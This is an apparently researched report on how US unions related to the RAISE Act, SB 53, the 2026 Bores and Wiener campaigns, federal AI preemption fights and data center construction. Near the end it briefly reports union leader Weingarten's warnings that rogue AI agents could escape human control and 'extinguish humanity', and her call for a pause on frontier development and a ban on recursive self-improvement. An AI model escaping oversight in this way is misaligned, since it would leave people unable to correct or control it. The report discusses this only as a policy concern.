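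The FAIR News Act had the coalition of unions that RAISE lacked. The New York State Assembly's *New York Legislature Passes Landmark Bill to Disclose AI-Generated News* lists the state AFL-CIO, SAG-AFTRA, the Writers Guild of America East, the NewsGuild and CWA District 1 among its supporters. SAG-AFTRA, which had campaigned for a frontier AI safety bill in California, was therefore active on AI in Albany too, but it isn't known to have said anything publicly about RAISE.

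Bores seems to have accepted this division of labor. He told Tech Brew, in *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety*, that RAISE handled only part of the problem and that his colleagues had bills on the workforce. Unions worked with those colleagues. Harry Bronson, for example, sponsors S8706B in the Assembly, along with many of the other bills in the federation's 2025 report.

### How RAISE lost its whistleblower section

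The first version of the RAISE Act, which the New York State Legislature published in March 2025, had a section titled "Protections, rights and obligations of employees". It barred developers from retaliating against anyone who told the company or the attorney general about an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. The section covered employees and corporate officers, as well as contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on that risk.

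Other parts of the section resembled ordinary labor law. Developers had to post a notice of these rights where employees would see it. The section could not reduce rights under a union contract. A developer that retaliated against employees could owe each of them up to $10,000 per violation.

The bill lost its section on whistleblower protections within about a month. The section was still there on May 12, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025). Plural's *S 6953* (2025) dates the last amendment to June 9, and the amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), has no such section. The legislature passed that version three days later.

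| Subject | March 2025 | Passed in June 2025 | Rewritten in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation against whistleblowers | Banned | Not covered | Not covered |
| Independent audits | Yearly | Not required | Not required |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Banned | No ban |
| Highest fine, first violation | 5 percent of computing cost | $10 million | $1 million |
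| Highest fine, later violations | 15 percent of computing cost | $30 million | $3 million |

Bores told MultiState that his office believed New York's Labor Law already covered "most (if not all)" of the conduct in the RAISE section. He had a point, because since 2022 Section 740 of that law has protected employees and individual contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if it breaks no law. Section 740 also lets them sue for lost pay, whereas the RAISE section only let them ask a court for temporary orders.

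But section 740 generally requires an employee to raise the problem with a supervisor before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger. RAISE would have let a researcher go straight to the attorney general. It would also have covered unpaid advisers, whom section 740 doesn't clearly protect. And a researcher who fears that an unreleased model might one day help a terrorist could struggle to show that the danger is "specific". So the cut weakened protection for AI safety staff, though probably less than the narrowing of SB 53 did in California, where the older law protects people who report lawbreaking.

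It's not known who asked for the whistleblower section to be cut. Industry had the opportunity to ask. Bores told Tech Brew that he had sent drafts to all the major developers in August and December 2024, received their proposed edits, and received more after he introduced the bill in March. Amendments followed in May and June. MultiState reported that the audits had raised cost and effectiveness concerns for developers, but it gave no such reason for cutting the whistleblower section. Developers may have objected to the section, or Bores may have found it easy to give up because he thought the law already covered it.

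No union is known to have protested when legislators removed whistleblower protections and audits from the RAISE Act. MultiState wrote about the change within days, but some of the bill's supporters missed it. Dance/NYC was still crediting the bill with both provisions in November, five months after their removal. Bores and Spence mentioned neither provision in their article and didn't ask Hochul to restore them.

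### What Hochul's rewrite meant for labor

Hochul proposed in December to replace RAISE with text taken almost word for word from SB 53, according to Axios. SB 53 protects whistleblowers on safety teams and gives unions three seats on the body planning CalCompute. The rewrite Gounardes introduced on January 8 includes neither provision (New York State Senate, 2026). New York thus adopted California's weaker duties for developers without the parts of the law that appealed most to unions.

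Both omissions could have innocent explanations. New York already has a general whistleblower law and a public computing project, Empire AI, which the rewrite exempts. It isn't clear whether Hochul's first draft left these parts out or the negotiators dropped them later.

Gounardes and Bores did win some changes to Hochul's proposal. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that they restored the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, required more detail in safety plans and gained a state office to oversee the law. None of these changes directly affects workers, except that the office will need staff. PEF may end up representing some of that staff, but there's no sign that it asked for the office.

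The three requirements Spence had praised in November survived in weaker form. Developers must still follow a safety plan, report incidents and send information to the state. The June version would have required a developer to report the theft of a model if the theft clearly raised the risk of critical harm. Under the final text, theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Public employees were meant to use this information to prepare, and the change leaves them less time to do so.

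The comparison with building codes also fits the final law less well than the version of RAISE passed in June. A building inspector can keep people out of an unsafe building. The June version came fairly close to that power by banning the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul's rewrite removed the ban.

The cut in maximum fines did not directly reduce what workers could receive. The only money an employee could have received under RAISE was the penalty for retaliation, which had already been removed in June. The final law lets any member of the public, including a developer's own staff, report a critical safety incident to the new office. If their employer punishes them for reporting, staff have to rely on the Labor Law.

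Labor had little reason to oppose Hochul over any of this, because she was deciding on its own bills at the same time. Eight measures in the state AFL-CIO's report took effect on December 19 alone, including the LOADinG extension, paid family leave for more construction workers and a ban on making employees repay training costs. She vetoed others, such as a bill requiring conductors on subway trains. A union that objected to the rewrite would have used up goodwill in the busiest weeks of the year, over a law that affected few if any of its members.

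### The sponsors' own work for unions

Gounardes has a substantial record on labor issues. In 2025 he sponsored the Wage Payment Integrity Act and a bill to let employees see their personnel records. Both passed the Senate but not the Assembly, according to the New York State Bar Association's *2025 State Legislative Update*. He also got a pension bill for New York City transit workers through both houses, but Hochul vetoed it. If a worker died before retiring, the bill would have given the family the full pension benefit the worker would have had by retiring on the day of death.

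He also works with unions on broader causes, and he sponsored the Senate version of the tax measure at the top of CWA District 1's budget agenda. Unions backed his New York for All Act, which would limit how far state and local officials help with immigration enforcement. The Immigrant Defense Project's *Unions Tell Governor, Legislature to Pass New York For All Act* lists CWA District 1, the state nurses' association and the retail workers' union among the signers of a letter supporting it.

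Gounardes more likely works on labor bills because he and his voters care about them than in exchange for union support for RAISE. CWA and the nurses got his help on taxes or immigration, but they aren't known to have done anything for RAISE. PEF did support RAISE, but there's no sign that he or Bores carried a bill for the union in return.

Bores's record is thinner, at least on AI at work. He told Tech Brew that he had bills on deepfakes and data transparency, which overlap with the state AFL-CIO's demands for performers and writers. He isn't the lead sponsor of the LOADinG extension, the two replica laws or S8706B. In January 2026 he joined DC 37's panel on worker protections and AI in public service, where the union's legislative priorities were bills that other people had written.

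## Union endorsements of the sponsors in the 2026 elections

Alex Bores and Scott Wiener both ran for Congress in 2026. Unions had supported their AI bills mostly through letters and listed positions, which took little money or time. In the campaigns, unions could spend money and volunteers' time on the two candidates. Many of New York's largest unions backed Bores, who lost the Democratic primary in June. In San Francisco, most unions backed Wiener's opponent, but Wiener won in November.

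### Why New York unions chose Bores

Bores ran in the 12th district, in Manhattan, which is so Democratic that the primary winner was almost certain to take the seat. His closest rival was Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, whom the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, supported.

DC 37 endorsed Bores in March, two months after putting him on its AI panel. Its executive director, Henry Garrido, said Bores cared about "good jobs, fair wages, and a government that actually works", according to West Side Spirit's *Race for Congress* (2026). The quoted statement doesn't mention AI, which is a little odd because Garrido had complained to state senators in January about a contractor's faulty AI program. He may not have seen Bores as an ally on that problem, or he may have thought wages would persuade more voters.

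The city's teachers' union, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), did bring up AI. Its president, Michael Mulgrew, praised Bores's record on working families and public education, said that he had "demanded tighter regulations on AI", and said that "Big Tech billionaires and their super PAC" were trying to silence Bores. But City & State's *UFT backs Alex Bores in NY-12* (2026) offers another explanation. Lasher had once worked for the charter school movement, which teachers' unions oppose. The UFT declined to back him for state senate in 2016 but endorsed him for reelection to the Assembly in 2024, so it was evidently willing to overlook his past when it had no better option.

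The state teachers' union and the union of City University staff had already endorsed Bores by then. CWA District 1 backed him too, as part of a list of congressional candidates. Describing the whole list, its vice president, Dennis Trainor, said working people needed leaders who would fight "the billionaire class". The Public Employees Federation, whose president had written an article with Bores in support of RAISE, is not among the unions City & State named, but it could be one of the "handful of other unions" the magazine mentioned.

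In June the New York State AFL-CIO called Bores "the union movement's clear choice". Its president, Mario Cilento, said Bores had passed laws that benefit working people, "including legislation to address the negative impacts of AI". No other labor body is known to have cited AI legislation so directly as a reason to elect one of the sponsors. Cilento didn't name RAISE, which the federation had never plainly said it supported, but he probably had it in mind, since it is Bores's best-known law. He was also responding to wealthy donors' spending against Bores over AI, which made the subject hard to avoid.

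No union is known to have endorsed Micah Lasher. In March, his campaign's *Endorsements* page featured only politicians, though unions may have endorsed him later.

### Volunteers against super PACs

The donors Cilento complained about were funding Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. Tech Brew reported that it had $100 million and had named Bores as its first target in November 2025. By late March it had spent $2.3 million on ads against him. Some of the ads attacked his former job at Palantir, a technology company that works for the immigration agency ICE, rather than his AI law.

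By mid-June the total had reached $7.6 million, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). The super PAC's donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen. It says it supports regulating AI but wants Congress to take the lead.

Cilento conceded that billionaires would outspend unions "every time" and promised "thousands of volunteer hours" instead. At least some of this work took place, since a photo caption in The Nation's *Alex Bores* (2026) records a "Workers for Bores" day of action in Hell's Kitchen Park on May 30. The state federation also recruited volunteers to canvass and make calls before the primary, but its appeal was for "pro-union candidates" in general, and the number of hours that went to Bores is unknown.

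As far as is known, unions gave him little money directly. The Federal Election Commission's *FEC Form 6* (2026), which campaigns use to report gifts of $1,000 or more just before an election, lists one gift from the stagehands' union, IATSE Local One. Unions can give a federal candidate no more than $5,000, according to Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, but they can give unlimited amounts to outside committees.

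Volunteers' time is hard to compare with advertising. Suppose union members gave Bores 10,000 hours of help that would have cost a campaign $30 an hour. That would be worth $300,000, or about 4 percent of what Leading the Future spent. Conversations with coworkers may well change more votes than ads do, but they would have to be far more effective to make up the difference.

The money that closed the gap came from another part of the AI industry. Groups partly funded by Anthropic spent more than $10 million to help Bores, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million. This made it awkward to describe the race as workers against billionaires, and neither Cilento nor Mulgrew mentioned the money on Bores's side in the statements above.

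After winning on June 23, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them on "protecting our kids, our jobs, our environment" (Fortune, 2026). Union support might have helped Bores answer the charge that he was one AI company's candidate, since unions had their own reasons to back him, but it was much less visible than the ads.

Bores's defeat doesn't show that union support in particular failed to sway voters. The state AFL-CIO, DC 37 and CWA District 1 also backed Brooklyn Borough President Antonio Reynoso in another New York City primary that day. He lost by about 20 points, and AI companies' money was not the main issue in that race.

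### How San Francisco's unions moved to Chan

Wiener's main opponents for Nancy Pelosi's seat were Connie Chan, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, and Saikat Chakrabarti, a former software engineer and congressional aide. Wiener and Chan, both Democrats, advanced from the June primary to the November election. No union is known to have endorsed Chakrabarti. The table shows the main union endorsements for Wiener and Chan.

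| Stage in 2026 | Unions for Wiener | Unions for Chan |
|---|---|---|
| Before SEIU's change in April | National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW), SEIU California jointly with Chan | SEIU California jointly with Wiener, two statewide teachers' unions |
| April and May | NUHW | SEIU California alone, California Federation of Labor Unions, San Francisco Labor Council, San Francisco building trades; 35 union logos on her website |
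| July | NUHW, California Conference of Carpenters | 40 union logos on her website |

In January, Chan countered Wiener's lead among party delegates partly with the teachers' endorsements, according to Hoodline (2026). SEIU California was more divided. Mission Local reported in April that SEIU Local 1021, which represents government and health care workers in San Francisco, wanted to endorse only Chan, while branches elsewhere in the state wanted to endorse Wiener for his work on the budget and transportation. Local 1021's members disliked Wiener's housing policies and his reluctance to call Israel's actions in Gaza a genocide. The other branches outvoted Local 1021, and the state council endorsed both candidates.

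SEIU California then withdrew its endorsement of Wiener because he opposed a local tax. Unions had put Proposition D on San Francisco's June ballot to tax companies whose chief executive earns 100 times as much as the median employee. They hoped the money would help close a $650 million city deficit and prevent layoffs. Wiener opposed the measure because downtown was still recovering from the pandemic, and said he would work to tax large corporations in Congress. Theresa Rutherford, the president of SEIU Local 1021, said a candidate's position on the tax "reveals who is standing with working people". SEIU California withdrew its endorsement in the same month that Wiener voted for the state labor federation's bill, SB 947.

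Two of the three labor organizations that supported SB 53, SEIU California and the state federation, backed Wiener's opponent. The third, the District Council of Iron Workers, has no known endorsement in the race. NUHW and the Carpenters backed Wiener, but neither had appeared on the support lists for his AI bills.

### The older dispute over housing

The building trades unions fell out with Wiener years before he wrote an AI bill. In 2020 he was pursuing a bill to let churches and schools build affordable housing on their land without local approval. Tim Paulson, who led San Francisco's Building Trades Council, said Wiener had refused to add labor standards and had "crossed a line". The state federation then essentially withdrew its endorsement of him, which 48 Hills (2020) called almost unprecedented. Wiener responded by listing unions that had endorsed him, including SEIU and a Teamsters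 council, according to the Bay Area Reporter.

The argument continued in 2024, when Larry Mazzola Jr. of the building trades accused Wiener of trying to remove "skilled & trained" language from housing bills. Such clauses require contractors to use workers from apprenticeship programs, many of which unions run. The Carpenters preferred a different approach and sponsored Wiener's SB 423, which sped up housing approvals and, according to Wiener's office, extended wage and health care protections to construction workers who lacked them. The construction unions disagreed about which labor standards a housing bill should contain, and each side backed a different candidate. Mike Casey, the president of the San Francisco Labor Council, accused Wiener of "pitting one set of unions against another".

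In its endorsement of Wiener, NUHW wrote that no legislator had done more to help Californians get timely mental health care. It cited several of his laws, including SB 221, which the union had sponsored. No endorsement is as clearly connected to SB 1047 or SB 53.

NUHW's president emeritus, Sal Rosselli, asked United Farm Workers co-founder Dolores Huerta to endorse Wiener, and she did in July, Mission Local reported. Casey said he knew of no earlier case in which Huerta had endorsed a candidate whom both the state and city labor movements had rejected. Her statement praised Wiener's support for workers, tenants and immigrants.

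### What unions spent on Chan

Unions were slower to spend on Chan than to endorse her. Mission Local reported in May that they had contributed just over $200,000 by the end of March. By May 11, a committee supporting her had raised about $650,000, nearly all from unions. The hotel workers' national union gave the committee $200,000 after its San Francisco branch argued for supporting her. In 2024, unions spent more than $1 million to keep Chan on the Board of Supervisors.

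This hesitation probably had little to do with Wiener. If Chan won, Mayor Daniel Lurie would choose her replacement on the board, and unions were fighting his plan to cut 500 city jobs. National unions didn't know her well, saw almost any San Francisco Democrat as acceptable, and were more interested in taking seats from Republicans.

After the primary, Rudy Gonzalez took leave from leading San Francisco's building trades to run Chan's campaign. Gordon Mar, a former supervisor and union organizer, said this went "way beyond the usual boots on the ground or financial contributions". No union leader is known to have done as much for Bores.

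Technology executives were on the other side from labor in this race and had spent heavily on a committee supporting Wiener, even though he had written the state's frontier AI law. Casey defended the unions' modest spending by saying, "You can't compare unions to corporations and AI." By the end of the campaign, at least $18 million had gone toward electing Wiener and $5 million toward electing Chan, according to Zhou and Gilman's *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole* (2026). Wiener won (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026).

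### AI bills, labor records and chances of winning

No union is known to have endorsed or opposed Scott Wiener because of his AI bills. In San Francisco, the unions' stated reasons concerned taxes, housing, the state budget and health care. They could easily have brought up AI, since Wiener's campaign made AI safety one of its main themes, alongside affordability and opposition to Trump, and Mission Local interviewed the candidates about technology policy.

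AI mattered more in New York, at least to the UFT and the state AFL-CIO. Bores told Tech Brew that the Democrats in his race would probably vote alike on most things and that AI set him apart. But both organizations mentioned the super PAC Leading the Future in the same statements as AI, so the PAC may have done as much as RAISE to make AI a reason for supporting him. Both also praised his wider record. Sponsoring an AI law was not a requirement for the state federation's endorsement, since it also endorsed Reynoso, a borough president who had no vote in the legislature.

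Unions seldom say publicly that they endorsed a candidate for their chances of winning, but Lorena Gonzalez, the California federation's president, told KQED that the choice in the governor's race would depend on "who can win" and who would work with unions. The federation needs a supermajority of its delegates to endorse anyone, which probably favors candidates who look viable. Still, it endorsed Chan over a better-funded opponent while she was struggling to reach second place.

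A candidate's chances of winning may have had more effect on how much unions did. Rudy Gonzalez said Chan's strong primary result had surprised unions that were holding back, and he expected them to commit. In New York, DC 37 endorsed Bores when a poll had him at 20 percent, Lasher at 19 and Schlossberg at 18. The race was close, but the union might have hesitated to endorse Bores at 11 percent, his share in an earlier poll for Leading the Future.

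## Where unions agree and divide on AI policy nationally

Unions that backed rival candidates in San Francisco, or paid little attention to the RAISE Act, have agreed on one point in Congress, that states should stay free to regulate AI. Federal preemption, a federal law or order that blocks state laws on the same subject, could undo both SB 53 and the workplace laws that unions sponsored. So labor and the sponsors of safety bills had a common opponent, whatever they thought of each other's bills.

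### The 2025 ban on state AI laws

In June 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee put a ban on state AI rules into its part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill. The ban would have lasted ten years, according to *Unions Urge Senators to Remove Ban on State-Level AI Accountability Laws*, from New York City's labor council (NYC CLC). On June 18 the AFL-CIO (2025) and 32 national labor organizations asked senators to remove the ban.

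The signers included unions that agree on little else about AI. SEIU and SAG-AFTRA, which had both backed SB 1047, signed with unions of nurses, teachers and office workers. Several construction unions also signed, including the electricians, the Iron Workers and the elevator constructors. An early release from the AFL-CIO's Transportation Trades Department, *Unions Urge Senators to Remove Ban on State-Level AI Accountability Laws*, gave a count of only 29 organizations besides the AFL-CIO, so a few probably joined late.

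Most of the unions' arguments were about their members' jobs. They described nurses whose schedules depend on secret algorithms, warehouse workers whose employers monitor them in bathrooms, and performers whose likenesses AI companies had taken. They came closest to the concerns behind SB 53 when they wrote that nobody could easily predict what AI systems would be able to do in a year, "let alone over the next 10 years".

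The Teamsters wrote separately. Their president, Sean O'Brien, called the ban "a disaster for communities and working people", according to the Dallas Express.

Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz then offered a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years. The AFL-CIO rejected it in its *Letter Supporting Amendment That Would Strike State-Level AI Regulation Ban* and asked senators to vote instead for Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey's amendment to strike the ban entirely. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 (Congressional Progressive Caucus, 2025).

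The Teamsters told members in *Stop the Big Tech Power Grab* that the union had gotten the ban removed. The union deserves some credit, but the 99 to 1 vote included nearly every Republican senator, and few of them depend on unions. Labor's refusal to accept a five-year ban may have mattered more, because it gave Democrats tempted by the compromise a reason to hold out.

Afterward, the AFL-CIO turned to the states. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that a task force planned model bills based on proposals in states such as California and Massachusetts. Lorena Gonzalez, the California federation's president, said the end of the ban had created "an urgency" to prepare other states.

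### The defense bill

That autumn, supporters of preemption tried again with the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. Unions responded within days of one another. The ILWU (2025), the dockworkers' union, wrote on November 19 that there was "no national security justification" for the idea. The next day Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, wrote to House members on behalf of 64 unions with nearly 15 million workers (AFL-CIO, 2025). The Teamsters asked their members to email Congress about driverless vehicles, surveillance and hiring software.

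On December 3 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the Transport Workers Union and Working Partnerships USA, a labor-aligned group, sent congressional leaders the *Labor Letter Oppose AI Preemption in the NDAA* (2025). They warned of lost dock jobs, algorithmic firing and automated manipulation of wages. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group, hosts the letter on its website, which suggests that safety advocates and unions were cooperating against preemption. But the three organizations wrote only about workers and the dangers of driverless vehicles, and did not mention biological weapons or AI models escaping human control.

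Congressional leaders released the final defense bill that weekend without preemption. Unions of performers, writers and journalists welcomed the omission and mentioned state laws on deepfakes, transparency and discrimination (Department for Professional Employees, AFL-CIO, *Arts, Entertainment, and Media Unions Applaud Exclusion of AI Moratorium*, 2025).

The AFL-CIO's letters of June 18 and November 20 don't name SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and neither does the teachers' and transport workers' letter. The omission means little in June 2025, when neither bill was law, but it means more in November and December, when Newsom had signed SB 53 and the RAISE Act was waiting for Hochul's decision. Shuler did bring up safety in general terms. She cited a Gallup poll in which 80 percent of adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development, and she accused technology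 companies of trying to thwart "AI safety measures". But she asked Congress to follow the AFL-CIO's own "AI Principles to Protect Workers".

Leaving the safety laws out may have been a sensible tactic, because a Republican from a farm state would probably care more about truck drivers than about a California law on frontier models. The unions still helped protect SB 53 and the RAISE Act, since preemption would have applied to those laws too.

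### Preemption bills in 2026

In May 2026 the AFL-CIO, the AFT, AFSCME and the Communications Workers of America were among 40 organizations that signed a letter on federal AI law, according to *40 Organizations* (2026). The Economic Policy Institute, a research group close to labor, led the effort. The signers wanted Congress to focus on workers' rights and to make any federal law "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could go further.

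A month later Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have had to undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

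This draft was a better test of labor's interest in safety laws than the earlier bans. SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate AI development, while a law like SB 947 regulates how employers use AI. A freeze on development laws might have blocked the sponsors' bills and spared most of the unions' own. Tech Times mentioned labor unions in connection with the "revolt" against the draft, but it isn't clear which unions objected, or whether they were defending the safety laws or feared that courts would read "development" broadly.

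The next preemption fight was about data centers. In November, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objected in its *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA)* (2026) that the bill would speed up data center construction and override the few powers that local, state and tribal governments have over technology companies. Labor's position on the bill is unclear. Construction unions would gain work if towns could no longer block data centers, so they have less reason to defend local control here than they had in 2025.

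### The split over data centers

Data centers have kept many construction workers employed in a weak market. Spending on them reached a record $6.5 billion in July 2026 and accounted for all of that month's growth in nonresidential construction, as Chris Mills Rodrigo reported in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (2026). Over two years, it totaled more than $133 billion. Excluding data centers, private nonresidential construction spending in June was nearly 8 percent lower than a year earlier.

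Data centers are still a small part of the construction industry. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) put them at 2.3 percent of all US construction spending. It put private spending on them at $50 billion in April, which must be an annual rate, given the monthly record in July. But a union looking for work cares about where the growth is, and Mike Monroe, chief of staff at North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), said data centers were "where a lot of the action is".

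NABTU is the national body of 14 construction unions, which represent more than 3 million workers in the United States and Canada. In March 2026 it announced a partnership with OpenAI to train construction workers, and in April a labor agreement for a data center campus that Oracle and OpenAI are building in Michigan. It also has a partnership with Microsoft.

Construction unions give the companies political help as well as skilled workers. They can bring members to a city council meeting or talk to local lawmakers when a project is unpopular. "It's helpful to have us in the room," Monroe told Bloomberg Law.

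Other unions wanted construction to slow down. In April, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centers until Congress passed rules on AI in the workplace. About half a dozen leaders of AFL-CIO unions stood beside him. Only the leaders of National Nurses United and the Association of Flight Attendants explicitly supported a slowdown, and only the nurses' union formally endorsed his bill. Jamie Brown, a co-president of the nurses' union, said hospitals were using AI to justify unsafe staffing and to replace nurses' judgment.

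The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) responded in May with a memo urging all of its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against any ban on data center construction and for strong labor standards on the projects. Even a temporary ban would hurt electricians, because they need a new project whenever they finish one. Todd Vachon, a labor researcher at Rutgers University, said that without construction they are "basically on unemployment".

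At its convention in June, the AFL-CIO adopted a resolution that both sides could accept. The federation demanded that companies build data centers with union labor and pay their share of energy and water costs, and it asked for more protection from AI at work. The resolution did not settle whether the country should build fewer data centers. Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, said it fell short. Shuler had argued in April that choosing between workers and the environment was "a false choice", but that doesn't help much with this dispute, because a town has to either allow a data center or reject it.

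Union officials have publicly disagreed about data centers. On August 21, Don Slaiman, the political coordinator of IBEW Local 26, argued in the New York Times that people who want to keep using streaming, online banking and chatbots should support data centers. His local had gained many more hours of work in Northern Virginia and taken on hundreds of new apprentices. On September 14, Tyler Turner, the president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, answered in the Guardian that labor should unite against building them because of the technology they make possible.

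Each had a good point about his own members. Electricians gain from a data center while building it, and office workers may lose from the AI that runs there for years afterward. The weakness in Turner's argument is that if one state's unions stop a data center, the company can build it elsewhere. The local electricians then lose the work, and the office workers still face the same software. Slaiman's argument leaves out the office jobs.

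Both of their unions had signed the June 2025 letter against preemption. The letter required nothing of the electricians, but they would lose work under a moratorium.

The split needn't turn the building trades against bills like SB 53, which the Iron Workers supported and which wouldn't stop data center construction. But if Congress paused the training of larger models, AI companies might order fewer data centers, and the building trades would have the same reason to object as they had with Sanders's moratorium.

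Mills Rodrigo argues that the disunity also hurts labor politically. Seven in ten Americans oppose having an AI data center built near them, and the AFL-CIO's leaders can't lead that opposition without offending some of their most powerful member unions.

### The teachers' union and AI companies

The AFT has 1.8 million members, including New York City's teachers, and has worked with AI companies more closely than most unions outside construction. In July 2025 it launched the National Academy for AI Instruction with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI and give them some say in how schools adopt it. Education International, a global federation of teachers' unions, described the academy as the first partnership on AI between a union and technology companies.

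The academy aims to train 400,000 educators and has a five-year budget of $23 million, according to World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten's AI "safety standard" is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026). Microsoft provides $12.5 million, OpenAI $10 million and Anthropic $500,000. The site is hostile to union leaders in general and sees the academy as a way to tie teachers to the companies' products. In MORE Caucus' *An Open Letter to AFT President Randi Weingarten* (2025), two New York chapter leaders complained that members like them had had little input, but saw potential in the academy.

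The money comes to about $2.50 per member per year, which is modest for a union of this size, and it doesn't seem to have bought the union's agreement. In May 2026 the AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, called for students to use screens and AI much less. Sparks (2026) noted that less than a year earlier, the union had wanted "a seat at the table" with the companies. In July the AFT's convention adopted *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a resolution that opposes AI tools for elementary school students and calls for a "tech tax" on AI profits and data centers. It also, somewhat awkwardly, promotes the company-funded academy while calling for AI research free from industry funding.

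The AFT has also used its access to negotiate a privacy and safety standard for schools with Microsoft. It announced the standard in September, and AFT (2026) called it "legally enforceable". According to the World Socialist Web Site, the agreement bars Microsoft from training AI models on student and teacher data but excludes general products such as Microsoft 365 and Copilot, applies only to school districts that ask for it, and expires after two years. If that reading is right, the exclusion is a serious gap, because schools use those products every day.

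By December Anthropic had accepted the standard too, as Weingarten wrote in *Response to JD Vance's Misinformation* (2026). Vice President Vance had accused the union of making a deal to put AI in schools. Weingarten replied that the agreement only protects data where schools already use AI.

Some teachers want stricter limits on AI in classrooms than the AFT's agreements set. *Why California teachers want a statewide pause on AI in classrooms* (2026), a guest commentary in CalMatters, called for a moratorium until teachers have had training and the state has stronger privacy protections. The AFT's agreements deal with schools, so they don't limit how companies develop or test frontier models.

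### Weingarten and catastrophic risk

Weingarten had raised broad fears about AI in 2023, when she spoke of "serious concerns for democracy and humankind" after a Senate forum, according to the AFT. But her union did not treat catastrophe as a priority for the next few years. The July 2026 resolution covers democracy, the environment, jobs, children and inequality at length. It opposes unrestricted AI in warfare but doesn't mention frontier models or the possibility that humans could lose control of them.

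Weingarten's emphasis changed in September. On September 15 she and Shuler took part in the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Sanders and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon were due to urge Congress there to move faster on AI, according to Maham Javaid's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs* (2026). Five days later Weingarten published AFT's *AI safety must be the priority* (2026), a column summarized as a call for officials to make safety "as important as innovation".

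VitalLaw's *AFT president says 'AI safety must be the priority'* quotes that column, in which she wrote that warnings of rogue AI agents that could "dominate and even extinguish humanity" were no longer science fiction. The entertainers who supported SB 1047 had used nearly the same phrase two years before her column. The hacking incident at OpenAI in the summer she wrote it may help explain why the head of a teachers' union used the phrase too.

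On December 1, Weingarten went much further in *We Must Keep Humans in Control* (2026), calling for an immediate pause on developing and deploying frontier systems that pose "potentially catastrophic or existential risks". The pause would last until enforceable, independently verified safeguards were in place. She also wanted to prohibit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own capabilities, possibly faster than people can supervise.

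Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would do any of this. Both bills had once included independent audits, but the sponsors had given those up by the time the bills passed. Weingarten was now asking for a similar outside check.

Weingarten's call for a pause on frontier development is the clearest sign so far that a major union leader has become concerned about catastrophic risk. It's weaker evidence about the AFT as a whole, because she wrote "I am calling for" a pause and the union's convention in July had adopted nothing like it. The AFT had also declined to support the data center moratorium. Weingarten explained in the spring that she wanted safeguards and was "deferring to the AFL-CIO", which includes the building trades. Such a pause could cause the same conflict with the building trades, and it's unclear whether she would still defer.

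She didn't break with the companies either, writing that she was not calling on anyone to walk away from firms that accept binding safeguards. Two days later she and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, published *AI Is in the Classroom. Privacy Rules Should Be Too* (2026), an article on student privacy. One could see this as inconsistent, but the partnership evidently hasn't kept her from asking for measures that would be costly to the academy's funders, since a pause would bind Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all help pay for it.

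The AFT worries about AI's financial risks as well as its safety. On the day of the Pro-Human Assembly, it asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to investigate the AI sector's rapid, debt-financed growth, which it feared could damage members' retirement savings. Teachers who have never thought about runaway AI could share that concern.

### Who backs which federal bills

Weingarten's statements would matter more to legislators if unions attached them to a bill. Three federal proposals deal directly with frontier models: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None would override stronger state laws. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the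 Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Trahan's revised version drops the freeze on state AI development laws that was in their June draft.

It isn't clear which unions, if any, support or oppose these three bills. They are recent, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, so some unions may not have decided.

Labor has much more visibly supported Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, which would tax large technology companies and put the money into an "AI Horizon Fund" for job training, apprenticeships and help for people who lose their jobs. *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026) includes praise from Weingarten, O'Brien and the leaders of two locals in Kelly's home state of Arizona, UFCW Local 99 and Teamsters Local 104.

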